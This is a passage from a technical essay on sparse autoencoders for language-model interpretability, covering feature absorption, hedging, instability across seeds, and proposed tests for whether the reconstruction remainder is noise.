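Sparsity also distorts features that form a hierarchy. The token "short" starts with S, so a feature for that word is never present without the more general feature "starts with S". *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) found that SAEs often merge the general direction into the specific latent and leave the general latent inactive on that word. The paper calls this feature absorption.

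Suppose "starts with S" has the direction (1, 0) and "short" has (0, 1), so the token "short" gives the activation (1, 1). With $\lambda = 0.2$, an SAE with one latent for each feature gives both a strength of 0.9, for a loss of 0.38. An SAE whose second latent points along (0.71, 0.71) uses only that latent, at a strength of 1.31, for a loss of 0.27. Its squared error is also half as large, because shrinkage affects one latent instead of two.

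Absorption can therefore make the remainder smaller while making the latents misleading. In one SAE for Gemma 2 2B, the main "starts with S" latent was inactive on "short". Instead, a latent for the word itself contributed about as much of the "starts with S" direction as the main latent normally would. The researchers found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones.

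A merged latent leaves a remainder when the strengths of the two features vary separately. If the activation is (2, 1) and the SAE uses only the merged latent, its closest reconstruction is (1.5, 1.5). The remainder is (0.5, −0.5), which has 10% of the activation's squared length, even though both features are in the dictionary.

Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption by dividing the dictionary into nested groups and adding a separate reconstruction error for each. A small group with no latent for "short" is still trained to reconstruct that token's activation, so its "starts with S" latent has to be active there.

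### Hedging

The small groups in a matryoshka SAE are more exposed to another problem, called hedging. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) showed that a dictionary with too few latents blends correlated features together. This comes from the reconstruction error rather than the sparsity penalty.

Suppose an SAE has one latent for two features. The general feature, (1, 0), appears alone on 30% of inputs and with the specific feature, (0, 1), on another 10%. Neither appears on the rest. If the latent points along (1, 0), it reconstructs the general feature perfectly and misses only the specific one, so the average squared error is 0.10. The direction with the smallest average error is about (0.96, 0.29). It leaves a squared error of 0.084 when the general feature is alone and 0.445 when both are present, which averages to 0.070 over all inputs.

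Training therefore favours the tilted latent, which leaves a remainder on 30% of inputs where the correct latent would leave none. On those inputs, the remainder contains a negative amount of the specific feature, even though the feature was absent from the input. Features that tend not to occur together also cause hedging, which mixes a negative component into the latent.

Even independent features affect each other through the SAE's offset. When the second feature appeared at random on 20% of inputs, the latent learned the first feature correctly, but the offset included 0.2 of the second. The remainder therefore contained −0.2 of the second feature on the 80% of inputs that lacked it.

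To look for hedging in real language models, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso added 64 latents to trained SAEs and continued training. The old latents changed along the directions of the new ones more than chance would explain, as expected if they had represented parts of features that now had their own latents. The effect was much larger in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer, but it persisted at 65,536, the largest size they tested. Wider dictionaries reduce hedging but tend to increase absorption. Changing the weights of the groups in a matryoshka SAE gave a better balance between the two problems but eliminated neither.

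These examples weaken the assumption by Engels and colleagues that no linear map of the activation can predict the error an SAE introduces. If a feature always has strength 1 when present, the remainder from shrinkage is exactly a tenth of the feature, and a linear map predicts it perfectly. A linear map also perfectly predicts the remainder from the tilted latent. The linear part of a remainder can therefore contain error made by the SAE. This probably matters less for the linear part that stayed constant as the Gemma dictionaries grew, because those SAEs have no L1 penalty and hedging should decrease as dictionaries get larger.

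### Dictionaries depend on the seed

If an SAE simply uncovered the features in an activation, retraining it from a different random start should give the same dictionary. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by changing only the seed. They matched the latents of two SAEs one to one and counted a pair as shared if the encoder and decoder directions both gave the same match, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Two SAEs with about 131,000 latents each, trained on a layer of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of them. A smaller pair for Pythia-160M shared 42%. Some of the latents that appeared in only one SAE were easy to describe, so the other SAEs had missed patterns a person could recognise.

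Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents each on layer 7 of GPT-2 and measured how often each latent recurred across them. About 52% of the latents in one SAE had a close match in at least 95% of the others, while about 10% had a close match in at most 5%. Deleting these unstable latents damaged reconstruction much less than deleting stable ones, even when four times as many were deleted to make up for their being active less often.

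The choice of design affected both stability and the size of the remainder:

| SAE design | L0 | FVU | Latents found in almost every SAE | Latents found in almost no other SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | 62 | 0.167 | 81% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.116 | 62% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.138 | 62% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.108 | 52% | 9.8% |

At nearly the same L0, the SAE with an L1 penalty left a remainder about 1.5 times as large as the TopK SAE's. The activations came from the same layer of the same network, so the difference must come from the SAEs. Shrinkage from the L1 penalty may explain part of it. The L1 SAE also had the more reproducible dictionary, so agreement between seeds does not guarantee a good reconstruction.

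Some of the instability arises even when SAEs reconstruct the activations equally well. For example, four latents spaced at right angles in a plane reconstruct every point in it equally well after being rotated within the plane. Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial data in which 20 of 100 features lay in one plane. Nearly every SAE recovered the other 80, but latents for the 20 recurred only about a quarter of the time. In GPT-2, the unstable latents of different SAEs also lay in largely the same subspace. The researchers say this doesn't prove that every unstable latent arises this way.

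More training data reduces some of the disagreement. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs for Gemma 2 2B with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. After 5 million tokens, the reconstructions preserved the network's predictions almost as well as the reference did, but only 2% of the latents strictly matched. After 50 million tokens, 29% matched. Their theorem guarantees agreement as data grows without limit only if training approaches the best solution and that solution is unique, apart from the order of the latents. A plane of features violates the uniqueness condition, and no amount of data would fix that. In the GPT-2 experiments, the unstable share levelled off at about 8% even after 10 billion tokens.

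### SAEs that stay close to their random start

If two SAEs can differ in so many latents and still reconstruct equally well, the exact directions may matter less than their number. Korznikov and colleagues tested this on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B by limiting what an SAE could learn. They froze the decoder directions at their random starting values in one version and the encoder directions in another. In a third, each decoder direction could move, but its cosine similarity with its starting value had to stay at or above 0.8.

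The third version scored close to a fully trained SAE on several evaluations. A language model's descriptions of its latents scored 0.88, compared with 0.90 for the trained SAE. On a test of editing one fact about a city, such as its country, without changing other facts, it scored 0.73 and the trained SAE scored 0.72. On detecting a concept from a single latent, it scored 0.66 and the trained SAE scored 0.72, although the version with a completely fixed random decoder reached 0.69.

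A direction that stays "near random" can still learn a lot. If its cosine similarity to its starting value is 0.8, it can have a similarity of 0.6 with a feature that was perpendicular to that value. Tighter limits reduced the explained variance, from 78.5% to 69.1% when the required similarity rose to 0.95. The fully trained SAE explained 85.2%, and the versions with a completely fixed decoder explained 43% to 57%. Across all the models and layers tested, the trained SAEs explained significantly more variance in 30 of 30 comparisons, but did significantly better at finding concepts in 21 and at editing facts in 20.

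Reconstruction therefore reflected the training most reliably, while SAEs with largely random directions could still score well on interpretability. Korznikov and colleagues present this as a criticism of the evaluations, not a verdict against SAEs. Researchers who call the remainder noise assume that the SAE has already extracted the network's features, and a high interpretability score is weak support for that assumption. Agreement between SAEs trained from different seeds is a stricter check. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents collapsed, although descriptions of the latents could still score well, as in earlier tests by Heap and colleagues.

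### Error without noise in the activation

An SAE's mistakes can create a remainder even when the activation has no noise in any of the four senses. Suppose a feature is either absent or present at strength 1, the activation is (0, 0) or (1, 0) accordingly, and the next layer uses the first number. One feature describes this activation completely, and the next layer uses all of it. When the feature is present, an SAE with $\lambda = 0.2$ returns (0.9, 0) and leaves a remainder of (0.1, 0).

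That remainder is noise only in the statistical sense, and only relative to this SAE. It is predictable and easy to describe, since anyone can compute it by dividing the activation by ten. It isn't functional noise, because without it the next layer receives 0.9 instead of 1. So although deleting real remainders does damage, those remainders could still come largely from the SAE.

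## Which tests could tell these readings apart?

Deleting the remainder harms a network's predictions whether the remainder contains a feature that the SAE missed or corrects a mistake that the SAE made. Other tests separate these two cases but can't distinguish other pairs, so a researcher needs several tests and a clear idea of what to expect from each.

### Predictions for five readings

The readings overlap in ordinary use, so a comparison needs narrower definitions:

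- Interference is a set of false readings that an earlier layer computed from overlapping features and wrote into the activation. Crosstalk that only misleads the SAE's encoder counts as introduced error.
- Unused structure has a pattern, but later layers do not respond to it.
- Unresolved structure consists of features that later layers use and the SAE has no latents for.
- Introduced error comes from the SAE's own mistakes.
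- Unstructured variation has no pattern beyond its average and covariance, like Gaussian noise, although the network computes the same values on every run.

The table gives the expected result of each test if the remainder consists entirely of one of these. The entries are inferred from the mechanisms behind each reading, not measured. Readings that share a letter within a row should give roughly the same result, so that test cannot tell them apart.

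| Test | Interference | Unused structure | Unresolved structure | Introduced error | Unstructured variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarge the dictionary | A. Hardly shrinks, because each activation contains thousands of small false readings | B. Shrinks if the structure is sparse, because training rewards any cut in error | B. Shrinks if the features are rare, because they gain latents (dense features behave like A) | A. Hardly shrinks, because the encoder still makes the same kinds of mistake | A. Hardly shrinks, because no small set of directions fits it |
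| Retrain the SAE and compare remainders on the same inputs | A. They agree, because the false readings are in the activation | A. They mostly agree, because both SAEs favour the same high-variance structure | A. They mostly agree, because both SAEs learn common features first | They partly disagree, because some mistakes depend on the seed | A. They agree, because the variation is in the activation |
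| Retrain the network and predict one remainder from the other | A. Works partly, because the data fix some overlaps and the seed fixes others | B. Often works, because both networks inherit patterns from the same text | B. Mostly works, because both networks need the features | A. Works partly, because some mistakes follow features that both networks share | Fails, because new weights produce different variation |
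| Swap in a matched remainder from another input | A. Predictions change but average loss hardly does, because other false readings mislead about as much | Neither changes, because later layers do not respond | B. Loss rises, because the other input's features are wrong here | B. Loss rises, because the new remainder does not correct this input's mistake | A. Predictions change but average loss hardly does, because neither remainder is informative |
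| Add the remainder back only at chosen layers | A. Little gain anywhere, because later layers filter out small false readings | A. No gain, because later layers do not respond | Gain at the layers that pass the feature on, because only some layers need it | Gain at every layer with an SAE, because each SAE makes its own mistakes | A. Little gain anywhere, because it does not help prediction |
| Use a network with known features | Matches false readings calculated from the weights | Lies in directions that the known later weights ignore | Equals the sum of the features without latents | Persists even if every feature has a latent | Appears only if the designer adds it |

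Only the last test gives a different result for every reading, and it applies to artificial networks. The next best are the swap and retrained-network tests, which each leave two pairs of readings indistinguishable.

In the layer test, the experimenter replaces the activations at several layers with reconstructions, then restores the remainder at one of them. By then, the replacements at earlier layers have changed the activation that reaches this layer. Restoring a fresh remainder, calculated from the changed activation, cancels the replacement at this layer. Restoring the remainder from the original run also brings back information that the earlier replacements removed, so some of the improvement attributed to this layer may come from undoing errors introduced at earlier ones. Experimenters should report which remainder they used.

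### Swapping in another input's remainder

To set up the swap, pair each activation $x$ with one from a different text, called the donor. Choose donors whose remainder $e'$ has nearly the same length as $e$. Because donors come from the same collection of texts, their remainders have the same covariance on average, and choosing donors by length distorts it less than rescaling them would. Then run the later layers on four versions of the activation:

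| Version | Activation | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Original | $\hat{x} + e$ | Everything |
| Deleted | $\hat{x}$ | The reconstruction only |
| Swapped | $\hat{x} + e'$ | The usual size and statistics of a remainder |
| Gaussian | $\hat{x} + g$, with $g$ drawn at random | The length, average and covariance of the remainders |

A swap moves the activation further than a deletion does. The squared distance from the original is

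$$\|e - e'\|^2 = \|e\|^2 + \|e'\|^2 - 2\,e \cdot e'$$

which is about $2\|e\|^2$ if the two remainders are unrelated, compared with $\|e\|^2$ for deletion. Some extra damage is therefore expected from any remainder that the network responds to. The Gaussian version moves the activation just as far, so a difference between it and the swap must come from something other than length and covariance.

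The experimenter should record both the KL divergence and the loss, because a swap can change the outputs without making them worse on average. Suppose the right output is always 4, and the network returns $4 + r$, where $r$ comes from the remainder and is 0.5 or −0.5 with equal frequency. The average squared error is 0.25. A swap changes the output on half of the inputs but leaves the average error at 0.25, while deleting $r$ reduces it to 0. Now suppose the right output is itself 4.5 or 3.5, and $r$ supplies the difference from 4. The error starts at 0, and deleting $r$ raises it to 0.25. A swap again changes half of the outputs, but this time it raises the average error to 0.5.

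Existing experiments come close to this design. Gurnee compared reconstructions with random points at the same distance, and Lee and Heimersheim showed why such points also need a realistic covariance. The verb experiment on Gemma 2 2B swapped remainders, but with donors chosen for a known difference in grammatical number. A matched swap over ordinary text would measure how much input-specific information matters on average.

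### One imagined remainder

The following numbers are made up. Suppose an SAE has an FVU of 0.20, and all five readings are possible.

Making the dictionary 16 times as large reduces the fraction of variance unexplained from 0.20 to 0.17. The additional 0.03 it explains is probably sparse structure, which the network may or may not use. The remaining 0.17 could be interference, introduced error, unstructured variation, or structure too dense for a sparse autoencoder to capture.

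The researcher then trains ten SAEs of the larger size, changing only the seed, and each leaves 0.17. For any two of them, the average dot product of their remainders on the same inputs, divided by the variance of the activations, is 0.11. If each remainder is a shared part plus a part unrelated to the others, the shared part accounts for 0.11 and the seed-dependent part for 0.06. Averaging the ten reconstructions should cancel most of the latter and leave an FVU of

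$$0.11 + \frac{0.06}{10} = 0.116$$

The 0.06 is probably introduced error, though some of it could be features that only a few of the SAEs learned, because the average draws on more latents than any single SAE does.

Last, the researcher swaps the averaged remainder between inputs. The loss was originally 2.30. It rises to 2.42 when the remainder is deleted and to 2.55 when it is swapped. The 0.11 therefore cannot consist only of interference, unused structure and unstructured variation, since none of these should raise the average loss much. At least part of it is dense or curved structure that the network uses, or a mistake that every SAE repeats, such as hedging.

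The swap alone would have shown that something in the remainder matters, but not whether it depends on the SAE's seed. Retraining alone would have shown that part of the remainder is shared across seeds, but not whether the network uses any of that part. Even together, the tests don't show how much of the 0.11 matters, because a small part of it could cause the swap's entire effect.

### How retraining became a test

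Researchers compared retrained networks before SAEs became common. They could not compare individual numbers in the activations, because entry 5 in one network need not correspond to entry 5 in another. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) instead finds a direction in each network so that the activations along the two directions correlate as strongly as possible over the same inputs. It then repeats this to find more pairs, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones.

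In *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018) used CCA to separate "signal" from "noise" within the training of a single network. They compared a layer partway through training with the same layer at the end, for image classifiers and small language models. Many directions kept changing after performance had stopped improving. The 100 directions that settled earliest remained stable, while the 100 least settled soon lost their correlation with earlier versions. Morcos and colleagues concluded that the unstable directions were probably noise that the network did not need.

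This inference from stability to use can fail. A network could replace one useful cue with an equally useful one late in training, and the method would label both as noise.

They also compared networks trained from different seeds. Five image classifiers trained on correct labels had more similar late layers than five trained on randomly shuffled labels, which can only be memorised. The memorising networks were no more similar to each other than to the networks trained on correct labels. Wider networks were also more similar to each other, and those with more similar activations classified new images more accurately (a correlation of −0.96 between accuracy and CCA distance). In these experiments, networks with different seeds agreed more when they generalised better.

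CCA produces many pairs of directions, and the overall similarity depends on how their correlations are weighted. Earlier work took a plain average, while Morcos and colleagues gave more weight to directions that account for more of the layer's activity. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) identifies a more basic problem. CCA ignores any invertible linear change to a layer, and no measure that does this works when activations have more dimensions than there are inputs. With 768 numbers per activation and only 500 inputs, for example, some weighted sum of the entries can match any pattern over those inputs, so any two such layers appear to agree perfectly.

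Their replacement, centered kernel alignment (CKA), compares how similar the inputs are to each other in each network. In its linear form, with the activations for the same inputs as the rows of $X$ and $Y$ and the averages subtracted, it is

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\|Y^{\top}X\|^2}{\|X^{\top}X\|\,\|Y^{\top}Y\|}$$

where $\|\cdot\|$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Kornblith and colleagues found that CKA reliably identified corresponding representations in networks trained from different random starts.

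CKA gives high-variance directions much more weight than low-variance ones, so it can miss differences in the remainder. Suppose each of two networks has two numbers per activation. The first has variance 9 and is the same in both networks, and the second has variance 1 and is unrelated between them. The plain average of the CCA correlations is 0.5, and the weighted average used by Morcos and colleagues is 0.75. CKA is 81/82, or about 0.99, even though a tenth of the variance is unrelated. Studies of remainders should therefore apply CKA to the remainders alone.

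Sparse dictionaries allow a different comparison. *SharedSAE* (2026) describes one dictionary for several language models, with a separate decoder for each. The method encodes an activation from one model, decodes it into another model's space, and measures how much of the second model's variance this explains on the same text. The score is the average over all ordered pairs of different models. Any part of an activation that a model's own SAE can rebuild but the shared code cannot would be specific to that model. The comparison would be cleanest between retrained copies of one network, since they share data and architecture.

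Retraining only the SAE has a different problem, because the result depends on the SAE's settings. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), about 64% of latents recurred across seeds when each SAE could use 64 latents per activation. The share was about 56% with 128 latents and close to zero with 256, even after a billion training tokens. A low share can therefore reflect the sparsity setting as well as the activations. Stability was also partly predictable, as six statistics from a single SAE ranked a stable latent above an unstable one 87% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

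Gerasimov and colleagues also trained a classifier to recognise one SAE's unstable latents from their directions, and it worked almost as well on another SAE's latents. The instability therefore has regularities, so comparing the subspaces that latents span, or the remainders themselves, is safer than matching latents one by one.

### Why agreement between seeds does not show use

Two networks with different seeds share their training data, and the data can create the same structure in both. Suppose text from one website always contains a certain formatting mark. Every network trained on that text may record the mark in its activations, even if no later layer uses it, because the network has to turn the input into numbers. The mark would then recur across seeds as reliably as a feature that every network needs. The LessWrong discussion of *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*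 makes a similar point about a single network, whose activations can contain structure that the model doesn't rely on.

Structure can differ between networks trained from different seeds and still be used. A network may store a fact along a direction that depends on its seed and have weights that read that exact direction. Linear comparisons allow for the change of direction, but they can still miss the fact if the second network computes it differently.

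If a pattern appears in several networks with random weights, training did not create it. Heap and colleagues found many latents that were easy to describe in such networks, so comparison with random networks is a necessary control. But this control cannot show that a pattern is unused, because a trained network can also use patterns that it inherits from the text. Only an intervention, such as a deletion or a swap, tests whether later layers respond to the pattern. A combined design would look for parts of the remainder that recur across trained networks but not across random ones, and then swap those parts between inputs.

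### Networks with known features

Many earlier synthetic tests of SAEs used fewer than ten independent features. Larger ones appeared in 2026, including the test by Korznikov and colleagues with 3,200 features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, went further, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Each artificial activation is a sum of features plus a constant offset:

$$x = \sum_i c_i\,w_i + b$$

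About 34 features are active at a time. Most of them belong to trees in which a specific feature, such as "golden retriever", can be active only if a more general one, such as "dog", is active. Related features also exclude each other, and how often features are active varies widely, as in text. The typical overlap between a feature and its nearest neighbour is 0.15, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate is what a billion features would produce in a network the size of Gemma 2 2B.

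They recommend SAEs with 4,096 latents, a quarter of the number of features, because SAEs for language models probably also have fewer latents than there are features. They used F1 to score how well each latent detected its best-matching feature. F1 combines precision (how often the feature is present when the latent is active) and recall (how often the latent is active when the feature is present). The best SAE design had an average F1 of about 0.88, while linear classifiers trained with the correct answers reached 0.974 on the 4,096 most frequent features. The SAEs therefore lost some information that a linear classifier could read from the activations.

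The benchmark also shows how the dictionary test can mislead. A matching pursuit SAE picks its latents one at a time, much as gradient pursuit does. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the same features into fewer dimensions, the other SAEs explained less variance, but the matching pursuit SAE explained more, even though its latents matched the true features less well. It had learned to fit the accidental overlaps between feature directions. A new method that shrinks the unexplained remainder of a real network's activations may also be fitting such overlaps.

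Tests with known answers can also check the measures themselves. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses the same artificial features to test whether popular scores for SAEs rise and fall with how well the SAEs recover the true features. In a much smaller toy network, Bal noticed that 82% of features appeared to share dimensions, even though there were enough dimensions for all of them. Training for 8,000 steps instead of 1,500 removed the overlap. With real activations, he could not have known that the result was wrong.

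Bal also measured how much of the error came from shrinkage. He kept the same active latents in an L1 SAE but refitted their strengths, which removed 91.2% of the SAE's reconstruction gap. The same step can be applied to an SAE for a real network, and if refitting removes much of the remainder, the SAE caused that part.

The artificial activations in *SynthSAEBench* contain no noise term, so everything an SAE fails to reconstruct is either a missing feature or a mistake. They are a good baseline for those two readings but cannot test for unstructured variation. Adding a known amount of noise would test whether researchers can recover that amount, which the planted-noise check by Engels and colleagues left open. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso warn that nobody knows how many features a real language model has or how strongly they correlate, so the settings are guesses, and real networks may contain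 kinds of structure that no one has thought to include.

### Why no test can certify noise

A test can show that a remainder contains structure, for example if a new dictionary shrinks it on unseen text, but a failed test shows only that the method used did not find any.

In the algorithmic sense, this asymmetry can be proved. Suppose a program could calculate the length of the shortest description of any string. Someone could add a loop that goes through all strings in order and prints the first whose shortest description exceeds a million bits. The whole program might take 10,000 bits, and it would itself be a description of the string it prints. This contradicts the requirement that the shortest description exceed a million bits, so no program can calculate this length for every string.

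Almost every long string is noise in the algorithmic sense, meaning that it has no description much shorter than itself. There are so few short descriptions that fewer than one string in a thousand has a description more than ten bits shorter than itself. However, no general procedure can confirm that a given long string is noise.

The remainder has a short description, since anyone with the network's weights, the SAE and a long enough text can recompute it. A simpler kind of description may also exist, but the remainder can still look like noise if the researcher doesn't think of the right test. Suppose the sign of one component of the remainder is the product of ten properties of the input, out of 1,000 independent properties that are each equally likely to be +1 or −1. Any probe that uses nine or fewer of the properties finds no correlation. Checking all $2.6 \times 10^{23}$ sets of ten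 would take about 8 billion years at a million per second. But a researcher who suspects a product of this kind can find the right ten from little more than 1,000 activations by solving a system of equations.

Pseudorandom generators are the extreme case, because cryptographers design them so that no test of feasible length should distinguish their output from random numbers. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce structure that is so well hidden, and even products of many properties are hard for networks to learn. Still, a negative result from a set of tests supports only a limited claim, for example that no linear map predicts more than 1% of the component's variance and no SAE with up to a million latents removes more than 5% of it. That claim is useful, but later tests can overturn it.

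### The free noise term

The theory behind SAEs says that activations are sparse sums of features, but some statements of it cannot be wrong, so no test can check them. *Evaluating and Designing Sparse Autoencoders by Approximating Quasi-Orthogonality* (2025) states the linear representation hypothesis as the claim that activations "can be represented as linear combinations of vectors". Any 768 linearly independent directions can represent every possible activation with 768 entries, so this claim holds for any network and even for random numbers.

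Adding sparsity makes the claim testable, but adding a noise term of unlimited size makes it untestable again. Any choice of features then fits any activation, because the noise is whatever the features don't account for, as McAllister argued about patterns in general. One researcher could write (3, 1) as 3 · (1, 0) plus noise and another as 2.6 · (0.6, 0.8) plus noise, and neither could be wrong. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) assumes that at most $k$ features approximate each activation well. That version is testable once someone specifies $k$ and how close the approximation must be.

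In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers have not consistently treated the hypothesis as something evidence could refute. The strong version, that all features are linear directions, is open to counterexamples such as circular representations of the days of the week. The weak version, that some features are linear directions, is hard to refute because a further search might always find one. They say that a claim needs to name the model, the place in the network, the definition of the feature and the test data. The definition can change the result. For example, linear probes on a model trained on the board game Othello distinguished black from white pieces with only 62% to 75% accuracy, but distinguished the current player's pieces from the opponent's with 99% accuracy.

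The noise term can also be a claim about function. In the comments on *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, an essay by a member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, the author describes the idea, which grew out of the work on toy models, that anything in the network that does not fit the feature picture would "function like noise". Deleting or swapping the remainder tests this claim directly, so it can be refuted. Deleting the remainders of ordinary SAEs does substantial damage, so the claim fails for those remainders as a whole. It could still hold for the remainder of some ideal set of features that nobody has found, but that version again protects the theory from refutation.

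One reply from defenders of the theory is that the weak version has plenty of support, because researchers have found many directions that correspond to a recognisable property and change the network's behaviour when edited. The essay's author accepts this, although in a later comment he calls the strong version outright wrong. This evidence about particular features does not imply anything about the remainder.

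Another reply is that the SAEs are at fault. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's SAEs failed even on artificial activations that were exactly sums of features. They conclude that the fault lies with the SAEs and not with the hypothesis that activations are such sums, which people often blame for SAE failures. The experiment shows that a large remainder is weak evidence against the hypothesis. It cannot show that the hypothesis is true of language models, because the artificial data were built to satisfy it. SAEs might also succeed when the hypothesis is false, in which case their success would be weak evidence for it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that dictionary learning can find interpretable features without superposition, and that superposition in large language models is still a hypothesis.

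Paulo and Belrose suggest treating an SAE's latents as a useful way to divide up activations, not as a complete list of what the model uses. On that view, the remainder is only what the chosen division leaves out, and we learn nothing about the network by calling it noise.

### What a stated noise model would commit to

A researcher who wants to keep both the strong theory and the noise term could state the noise model in advance:

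$$x = \sum_{i \in S} a_i w_i + \xi, \qquad |S| \le k, \qquad \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|\xi\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \bar{x}\|^2} \le \tau$$

Here $\xi$ is the noise, $k$ limits the number of active features and $\tau$ limits the share of the variance that counts as noise. Besides numbers for $k$ and $\tau$, and the layer and texts they apply to, the model would need to specify:

- the covariance of $\xi$, and whether its size depends on the features that are present
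- the number of features in the dictionary, without which any activation could have a direction of its own
- the effect of swapping $\xi$ between inputs, for example that the average loss rises by less than 0.01
- whether $\xi$ should recur in a retrained network

Each assumption of a noise model can be tested. In the simplest model, the whole remainder is Gaussian, with a fixed covariance and no relation to the features. This model has already failed, because Engels and colleagues could predict most of the variation in the remainder's squared length from the activation. Their result does not refute a model that applies only to the constant linear part of their fit, which is 0.064 of the variance.

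The limit $\tau$ need not be an arbitrary choice. Instead of fixing it, a researcher can charge for noise in bits and compare the total with the cost of adding latents. For Gaussian noise spread evenly over $m$ dimensions, reducing the FVU from $v_1$ to $v_2$ saves about

$$\frac{m}{2} \log_2 \frac{v_1}{v_2}$$

bits per activation. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B, going from 0.20 to 0.19 saves about 85 bits. An SAE with 16,384 latents that already uses 60 of them needs about 8 bits to name one more, and perhaps another 8 to give its strength. The extra latent pays for itself if it reduces the FVU for that activation by more than about 0.002. Noise is then whatever no latent can remove at a profit. The answer still depends on the assumed form of the noise and on the precision of the strengths, but both are stated, and another researcher can dispute them or propose a model with a shorter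 total.
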